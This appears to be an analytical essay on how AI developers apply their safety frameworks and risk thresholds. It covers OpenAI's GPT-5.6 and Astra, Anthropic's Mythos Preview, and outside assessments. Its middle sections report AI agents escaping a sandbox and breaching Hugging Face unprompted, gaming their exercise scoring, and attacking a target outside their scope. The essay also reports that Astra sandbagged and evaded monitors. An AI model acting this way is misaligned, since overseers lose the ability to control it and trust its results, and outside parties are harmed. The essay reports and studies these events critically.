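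A company can also apply an old report to a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

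The inference is plausible, but comparing the two scores exaggerates the change, because Deep Think uses much more computation than Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode. The previous version of Deep Think had scored about 45%, and a rise from that to 85% is surely still a material increase. However, skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of whether the model had become more dangerous. If Google did run new tests before the launch, it followed the most important part of its policy, and the public lacked only the results.

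In July 2026, Google faced a similar complaint about Gemini 3.5, that it had no safety report comparable to those for other leading models.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy to go with its Preparedness Framework. It explains how the company meets the requirements of the EU's code of practice for AI and of California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its risk tiers, numbered 1 to 3, describe increasingly dangerous capabilities.

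The Midas Project, a watchdog, complained in September that OpenAI was not using its risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving any of them a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. It emphasised loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, and which had become a pressing concern after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July.

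OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. These statements did not explain why the tiers were missing.

The missing determination hardly matters for cyber offence and CBRN weapons, because the upper two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Readers can therefore work out most of it from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

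| Category | Closest part of the Preparedness Framework | What readers could infer about GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tier 2 matches High, and Tier 3 matches Critical | Tier 2, since OpenAI treated it as High and said it was not Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Tier 2 matches High, and Tier 3 matches Critical, for biology and chemistry | Tier 2, since OpenAI treated it as High |
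| Loss of control | Some overlap with AI self-improvement | No tier |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier, since the framework does not define any |

Similarly, Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity implies Tier 3.

Fortune's account overstates the problem. It says that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories, but the GPT-5.6 card has long sections on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical capabilities. It also says that OpenAI committed to assigning a tier in each category, but OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

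The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. In the framework, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and it describes what a model at each tier can do. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks, but far less well than an expert, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up. A Tier 2 model matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

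The GPT-5.6 card contains much evidence relevant to these descriptions. OpenAI tested how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning and how far the model could control what it wrote in that reasoning. Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging, and AISI examined whether it would undermine safeguards. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted when working on code, though it rarely did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has an alignment section. On 9 September, the company added a warning to that section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

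OpenAI had therefore studied the subject but had not published a conclusion about the size of the risk. Its biology argument for o3 also lacked such a conclusion, although OpenAI had at least announced a determination for that model.

The tiers may be part of the reason. A model that does expert-level work but cannot evade monitoring is too capable for Tier 1 and not deceptive enough for Tier 2. This probably describes a strong coding model, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify where to put one. The company does warn that its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. That might justify revising the tiers or reporting a result in words, but it is a poor reason to report nothing, since OpenAI chose to include the tiers in a document it wrote to satisfy the law.

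It is less clear whether the omission broke the law. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some room to leave them out. But elsewhere it wrote, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It promised to document its results in a model report and to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting", but it did not promise to publish a tier for each model.

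OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. Under the EU's code, developers send their model reports to regulators and need not make them public. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, along with their results, when it releases a new model. If OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 for loss of control, it had to publish a summary of what it concluded. OpenAI could argue that the alignment results were that summary. The Midas Project has a good case if the law requires a conclusion, but a fairly weak one if test results are enough.

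A later lawsuit may not resolve this. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the case centres on the models' attack on Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. But it also accuses OpenAI of not following its internal policies, so the court may have to decide what some of them required.

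### Assessments by other organisations

When a developer doesn't publish a determination, others can test the model themselves. The broadest attempt in 2025 was *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), which assessed 18 models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. Eight of the models came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen were open-weight models that anyone could download, and five were commercial products.

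The laboratory set two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. If a model is above the yellow line, the developer should strengthen protections and control access. A model above the red line is too dangerous to keep developing or using until someone reduces the risk.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it said that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Its tests in these fields covered finding errors in laboratory procedures, knowledge of biological and chemical hazards, and refusal of dangerous requests.

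Anthropic and OpenAI had reached much the same position about their best models that summer. Those companies added protections as a result, but a finding from Shanghai did not oblige any developer to do anything.

The study was also a poor substitute for the missing reports, because it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The developer of each tested model also had a more capable one on the market, and a reassuring result for the smaller model is weak evidence about the larger one.

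Findings on self-replication depend heavily on where the assessor sets the threshold. In 2024, Fudan University's researchers placed Qwen2.5 72B past a "red line" for copying itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same model seven months later and put only certain reasoning models in its yellow zone, so Qwen2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model, must have been in the green zone. The laboratory described self-replication as copying a whole system onto other machines or clusters without supervision. This is harder than Fudan's task, which used a prepared machine, so the two teams could agree on everything the model did and still classify it differently.

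In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three open-weight DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need the company's cooperation. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with particularly large gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American models.

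These verdicts compare models with one another, not with a threshold. By late 2025, trailing the leaders was not very reassuring. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High in biology, so a slightly weaker model could also have been near that threshold, and DeepSeek's was far more willing to help. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, so readers may suspect bias in how it presented the comparison. But because DeepSeek's weights are public, other researchers can repeat much of the work.

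METR has monitored open-weight models without a government's backing. In early 2025, it tested DeepSeek-V3 on tasks that required working autonomously and found no evidence of dangerous capabilities beyond those of existing models such as GPT-4o. This finding applies to autonomy at that time, but not to biology, which the tests did not cover. People can keep retraining an open-weight model and building better tools for it, so evaluators would have to retest it to keep the finding current.

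### What outside testers cannot see

Open-weight models are in one way the easiest to assess, because a tester can retrain them to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and then measure what they can do. Outsiders testing a closed model usually get the customer version, with its refusals and filters, unless the developer agrees to provide another. AISI needed this cooperation to test GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters off. A developer that publishes no determination may also be unwilling to arrange access.

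The public version may also be less capable than the one some customers use. OpenAI plans to reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. An independent researcher without that status would test a more restricted version, and could accurately report that it fails at tasks the same model performs for those defenders.

Outsiders know even less about what happens inside a company. OpenAI's newer framework covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards while training and experimenting with models. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI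 had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Nobody testing the finished product could have discovered the others, although they are some of the most relevant evidence for a loss-of-control tier.

Since 2026, outsiders have also found it harder to interpret a model's failure on a test. Developers used to rely mostly on refusals, which are easy to recognise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can intervene while it is writing an answer. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can interfere with harmless work. Testers can at least exclude a question if they can see that a safeguard intervened. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, pointed out a worse problem with Claude Fable 5, whose hidden restrictions can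 make a refusal look like a failure.

Suppose a university team gives a hypothetical model, Heron, 100 difficult biology questions and it answers 30 correctly. Heron may be able to answer only 30. Or a hidden safeguard may have spoiled 60 of its answers, and Heron got 30 of the remaining 40 right, or 75%. The team would see the same score either way. If the safeguard were visible, the team could report 30 out of 40 and note that the other 60 were missing.

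The team could look for signs of a hidden restriction by adding harmless questions of similar difficulty. If Heron scored well on those and poorly on the sensitive ones, a safeguard might be responsible. The gap might also come from less training on dangerous subjects, perhaps because the developer had removed them from the training data.

The developer could fix most of this without switching off its safeguards by giving approved testers a record of which answers a safeguard had blocked, altered or passed to a weaker model. Testers would still not know what Heron would have written without the safeguard, but they would no longer mistake a blocked answer for a wrong one. The record could help an attacker find gaps in the safeguards, which is a reason to share it privately and only after the test.

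## A security breach as evidence that a threshold was crossed

Outsiders seldom learn what a developer's unreleased models can do. In July 2026, they learned a good deal about an unreleased OpenAI model because it had broken into another company's computers.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, which the company later called Internal Model 1. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran many copies of each model as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

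According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July through an unknown flaw in supporting software. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and combined them with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data. It worked out only on 20 July that its own models were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

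While this was going on, OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity but not Critical, in a GPT-5.6 system card dated 9 July. OpenAI had said in the preview's system card that Sol could find flaws and parts of attacks but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened (well-defended) targets. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol never produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI warned that such tests could not capture every way of using a model. It published no rating for Internal Model 1.

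### The critics' case in July

Four days after the disclosure, three critics argued that OpenAI seemed to have passed its own highest threshold, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode said "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria" and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Calvin had also disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework in the February argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

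Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought that, on a plain reading of the threshold, the model had crossed it. The model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained together several unknown flaws. But he thought this could be disputed, because the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the breach might not have been severe enough.

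Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. This is the easiest of the three positions to defend, since it holds even if the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once the company had finished its review.

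Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version did not specify any, so a Critical finding in July would have required OpenAI to stop work on the model. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 and models derived from it. A Critical rating would have changed little for that model, but it would have raised the question of what else OpenAI should halt.

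### Unknown flaws in many hardened systems

A model can meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The other is to devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The agents found previously unknown flaws. The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three across the two companies, and OpenAI later described others.

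The severity of the flaws is harder to judge. Johnston suggested that the threshold might require something like a flaw that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's report partly supports this doubt. The agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server, but by misusing access they already had. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems exploited an operating system flaw, but it was already public. However, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a company's servers is severe by most standards, and OpenAI's framework does not specify a severity scale.

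The word "many" is a bigger problem for the critics, because the unknown flaws were mainly in two places, OpenAI's supporting software and Hugging Face's platform. It is also debatable whether either is a critical system in the way a bank or a power grid is, although OpenAI lists attacks on its own infrastructure among the dangers the threshold is meant to cover.

The breach fits the condition about human intervention much better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes actions by the agents "that no human directed". When staff intervened, they made the attack harder. In early July, for instance, they rebuilt the supporting software after agents had overloaded it, and the agents found another way out.

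The breach therefore satisfies part of the first definition, but it can't show that Internal Model 1 could have done the same to many critical systems.

### A new strategy from a high-level goal

The second definition doesn't require many systems or every level of severity, and the breach matches it fairly closely.

The attack ran end to end, from inside a closed test environment to another company's private data. It was also novel in the sense suggested by OpenAI's framework, which gives attacks that use unknown flaws as an example of novel operations. OpenAI called the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

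It is debatable whether the targets were hardened. Exposed credentials helped the agents considerably, and OpenAI had missed several warnings. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. But OpenAI wrote in its report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which closely matches the wording of its own threshold. OpenAI was drawing security lessons for other companies and may not have had the threshold in mind. Even so, it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue now that the targets were not hardened.

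The remaining condition is that the model receives only a high-level goal. Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were supposed to solve exercises, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked login against an outside company was "potentially outside intended scope". On this evidence, the agents needed even less direction than the threshold allows, because they chose the target themselves.

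But outsiders cannot fully check this. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Companies can adapt the standard prompts that come with ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) said only that models in the test are told to pursue advanced attacks along complex paths. If the prompt contained detailed tactical advice, the agents had more than a high-level goal, though the advice would have concerned a different target.

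Another objection is that the threshold refers to a model, while some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were among about 1,200 agents that shared work on an improvised message board, which OpenAI wrote took them well beyond what any one agent might achieve. But the agents were copies of the same two models, and they organised themselves. An attacker with enough money could also run 700 copies, so it seems wrong to exclude what a model can do in a group. OpenAI would do better to state in the framework that the threshold covers this, because a test of a single agent could miss the ability entirely.

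On a plain reading, Internal Model 1 probably met the second definition. The case that Sol met it is much weaker. One Sol agent repeated an attack on Hugging Face that other agents had already developed, but it failed to get further into the system. Others copied small amounts of private data using exposed credentials or ones that other agents had shared. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that Sol could not carry out a complete attack by itself.

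### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra, which it said had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

OpenAI continued some development. By 18 August, some Astra training and testing had met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold. OpenAI says it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. This is compatible with the framework if the new requirements counted as a Critical standard, since OpenAI has to halt development only until it has specified one. But OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework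 before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026. OpenAI therefore set the new standard in a series of announcements while it was already developing the model it applied to.

Two results from the tests behind the 1 September finding relate to points from July. Astra completed an attack on a browser, which Sol had not managed. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of an operating system, which is close to the kind of ability Johnston had thought the threshold might require. In a test meant to cover only known flaws, Astra found and used two unknown ones.

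OpenAI summarised the result as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This summary loosely follows the first definition but omits the words "critical" and "of all severity levels". The company did not say whether Astra also met the second definition.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be acting without permission. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without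 being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. This makes monitoring a weaker safeguard, although OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to behave well.

The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". Within a year and a half, OpenAI had a model that crossed it, and the model was on sale two days after the announcement.

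### The missing rating

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to review the breach with its safety bodies under the Preparedness Framework once it had finished investigating. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the planned fixes had gone through its usual safety governance. It did not say whether Internal Model 1 had reached a threshold, either in that report or in the shorter account it published the same day.

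| Model | Part in the July events | OpenAI's published cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Model 1 | Led the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated an attack and copied some private data | High |
| An unnamed research model from Astra's family | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind | None |
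| Astra | None | Critical, from 1 September |

In August, OpenAI still treated an updated version of Sol as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given Internal Model 1 that rating. OpenAI may have judged Internal Model 1 to be below the Critical threshold, or may not have judged it at all.

OpenAI can reasonably defend not publishing a rating, because it promised in its framework to publish results only for major deployments, and this model was never for sale. Not having made a rating at all would be harder to defend, because the framework covers internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and OpenAI had described the model as "even more capable" than Sol. Readers cannot tell whether the company reached a conclusion privately, as with the missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6.

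Johnston also asked where the misalignment safeguards disputed in February were. OpenAI had said then that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but that claim is hard to make about a model that attacked another company for days. OpenAI could still reply that the rule covers only large-scale internal use and that few staff used Internal Model 1. For Astra, OpenAI no longer disputed the need for safeguards. It wrote in the system card that the model's hacking skills and ability to act autonomously required them "even for internal deployment".

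### How much an incident can prove

A real breach has some advantages over a test. Hugging Face built its defences to keep attackers out, not to measure a model, so nobody can object that the target was artificial. The breach also showed clearly what the agents could do, while their ExploitGym scores from that run would have been almost useless. By then the agents could produce the expected answer to any exercise without solving it, a method they had worked out within hours of finding one another. Outside investigators told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

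One success is also enough to show that a model has an ability, but not how often it would succeed. Suppose each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in. With 700 agents trying independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97% (1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰), and a successful agent could then tell the others. The breach would look the same if each agent's chance were much higher. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify a success rate, so this uncertainty is not a reason to withhold a Critical rating, but it matters to anyone estimating how often such attacks will succeed.

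The conditions were also uncontrolled. Some agents had far more computation for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which gave the agents a reason to keep looking for other routes. The attack might have failed with fewer agents, or if nobody had left credentials online. Finding out would require rerunning the model in a copy of the original set-up, but OpenAI has locked the model away. METR has since argued that outside experts investigating serious incidents should be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

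Much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which changed its account. It first called the unreleased model "pre-release", but a week later described it as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. It also said at first that the agents were trying to get test solutions, but later wrote that most already had them. The later versions are probably more accurate because the investigation had gone further, but a critic who relied on the first announcement would have been wrong about the agents' motive.

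The breach is better documented than most tests in a system card. Hugging Face published its own account, with code and records from its systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher, who spent six days in total at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but limited their work to 7–13 July. They studied why the agents behaved as they did, not whether a model had crossed a threshold.

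A breach also depends on a model's inclinations, whereas the Critical threshold concerns only its capabilities. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving an exercise. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of cases. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking. A developer therefore can't cite a lack of incidents as evidence that a model is below a threshold.

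### Astra's rating and the July critics

The critics' July claim was about Internal Model 1, so Astra's rating does not show that they were right. OpenAI rated Astra on separate tests, and a later, stronger model can cross a threshold that an earlier one did not.

OpenAI's main examples for Astra indirectly support the argument that the breach showed a threshold had been crossed. The examples were one browser and one operating system. If these satisfy a threshold about "many" systems, the breach of two companies' systems comes closer to satisfying it than it seemed to in July. The comparison isn't exact, since browsers and operating systems are probably much harder targets, and OpenAI has published no results for Internal Model 1 on either.

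The rating also counts against the suspicion that OpenAI would never admit to a Critical model. But the admission had milder consequences in September than it would have had in July, when OpenAI had no Critical safeguards in place and would have had to halt development. There is no evidence that the prospect of a halt influenced OpenAI's silence about Internal Model 1.

OpenAI could still publish a rating for that model and explain it. A Critical rating would mean that a model at the company's highest risk level had run for weeks without adequate monitoring. If OpenAI rated the model High, it would have to say which part of the second definition the attack on Hugging Face did not meet.

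## Critics who said the danger was overstated

In April 2026, critics said Anthropic had overstated a danger after it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic gave the model only to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

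### What Anthropic claimed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about, "in every major operating system and every major web browser". They reported thousands of flaws they believed were of high or critical severity.

Mythos Preview also turned flaws into exploits, or working attacks, far more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But more than 99% of the new flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few, and they admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

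Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company had assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its concern about hacking was a separate judgement, so critics could dispute the evidence but had no written threshold to compare it with.

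### False alarms

Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Khlaaf also said that Anthropic's restrictions on access had prevented independent experts from checking its claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel".

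A tool that flags every line of code will find every real flaw, so false positives matter. Carlini and colleagues reported that professional reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised Anthropic for basing claims about thousands of flaws on so few reviews. But 198 is a reasonable number, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that Anthropic filtered the findings before the review, partly by asking the model itself whether each one was real.

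False positives were a minor problem for some flaws. Many of the published examples were memory errors, which an automatic tool can confirm by detecting the crash. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive among the memory errors in FFmpeg, a widely used video library.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the missing false-positive rate for open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. These results answered much of Khlaaf's question about false positives, though six weeks late. They still did not compare the model with older tools.

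In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws almost five months after the launch. Among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger also listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202), which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% were real.

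The evidence on severity is fairly damaging, but the comparison of withdrawn and fixed findings is not. Anthropic had withdrawn about 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, roughly the share expected from a 91.4% rate. Most of the others were waiting for a fix. A more serious limitation is that only about a tenth of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached the ledger.

### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

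Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic researcher, founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws. In April, he reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he had tested eight cheaper models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and the smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

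Fort had given the models a good deal of help. He isolated the faulty function and supplied background. For OpenBSD, he also told them to consider how numbers wrap around when they get too large, which is central to that flaw. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and a request to find a vulnerability. Fort's models also had no tools, could not run the code and did not build working attacks.

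After a reader asked about false positives, Fort gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one recognised that the code was safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. Reporting a flaw in both the original and the corrected code does not show that a model can tell them apart. Fort openly reported these results and did not claim that small models could do the whole job, although some people who cited the work implied that they could.

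Semgrep, another company that sells security tools, describes a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and no hints. None fully explained either flaw in eight attempts. For the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the problem in two attempts. It did so in all eight when given only that function, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look.

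Eight attempts are few, however, compared with the roughly one thousand times Anthropic ran its own set-up on OpenBSD. AISLE answered part of the criticism in *System Over Model*, which reports that the company's software scanned an entire codebase with small models and found the FreeBSD flaw again. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a security researcher, notes that AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

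The sceptics' best evidence came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, describes the model's findings in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Of five supposed vulnerabilities, one was real but low in severity, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The model's report also described about twenty other bugs, with "barely any false positives", but earlier AI tools had led to more fixes.

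Anthropic's defenders replied that people had already checked curl so thoroughly that little was left to find. That explanation became less convincing when AISLE scanned the repaired version and found six more vulnerabilities. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern across 21 large organisations, whose published high- and critical-severity flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. It noted that Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same spending. Epoch AI therefore thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, although the model seemed to raise fewer false alarms.

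### Building attacks

These replications did not test Anthropic's main reason for caution. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort accepted that the model might have an advantage here.

Independent tests suggest that Mythos Preview was better than other models at exploiting software flaws. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one or two. Anthropic had supported the benchmark's development. The results also weaken the computer scientist Cal Newport's argument, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, that the ability was not new because Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 flaws.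 Opus 4.6 rarely managed to exploit the flaws it found.

AISI, which had no product to sell, reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Nobody was defending the test network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems if it already had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests are good evidence of a real advance, but they don't show how much damage the model could have done after a general release.

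### Whether to release the model

A critic could accept all of this and still think Anthropic was wrong to restrict access to the model. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, said "the technology is not too dangerous to release" in *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Star. He argued that hoarding such a tool does not solve the real problem. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, said outside experts could not prepare for a model they could not test.

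Anthropic and McGraw both expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They disagreed about the period before then, when the risk depends on how fast people can fix flaws. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. A general release would have given attackers the same tool without giving maintainers any more time. This is a good argument for some delay, but the restriction also left most organisations unable to check their own code with the model.

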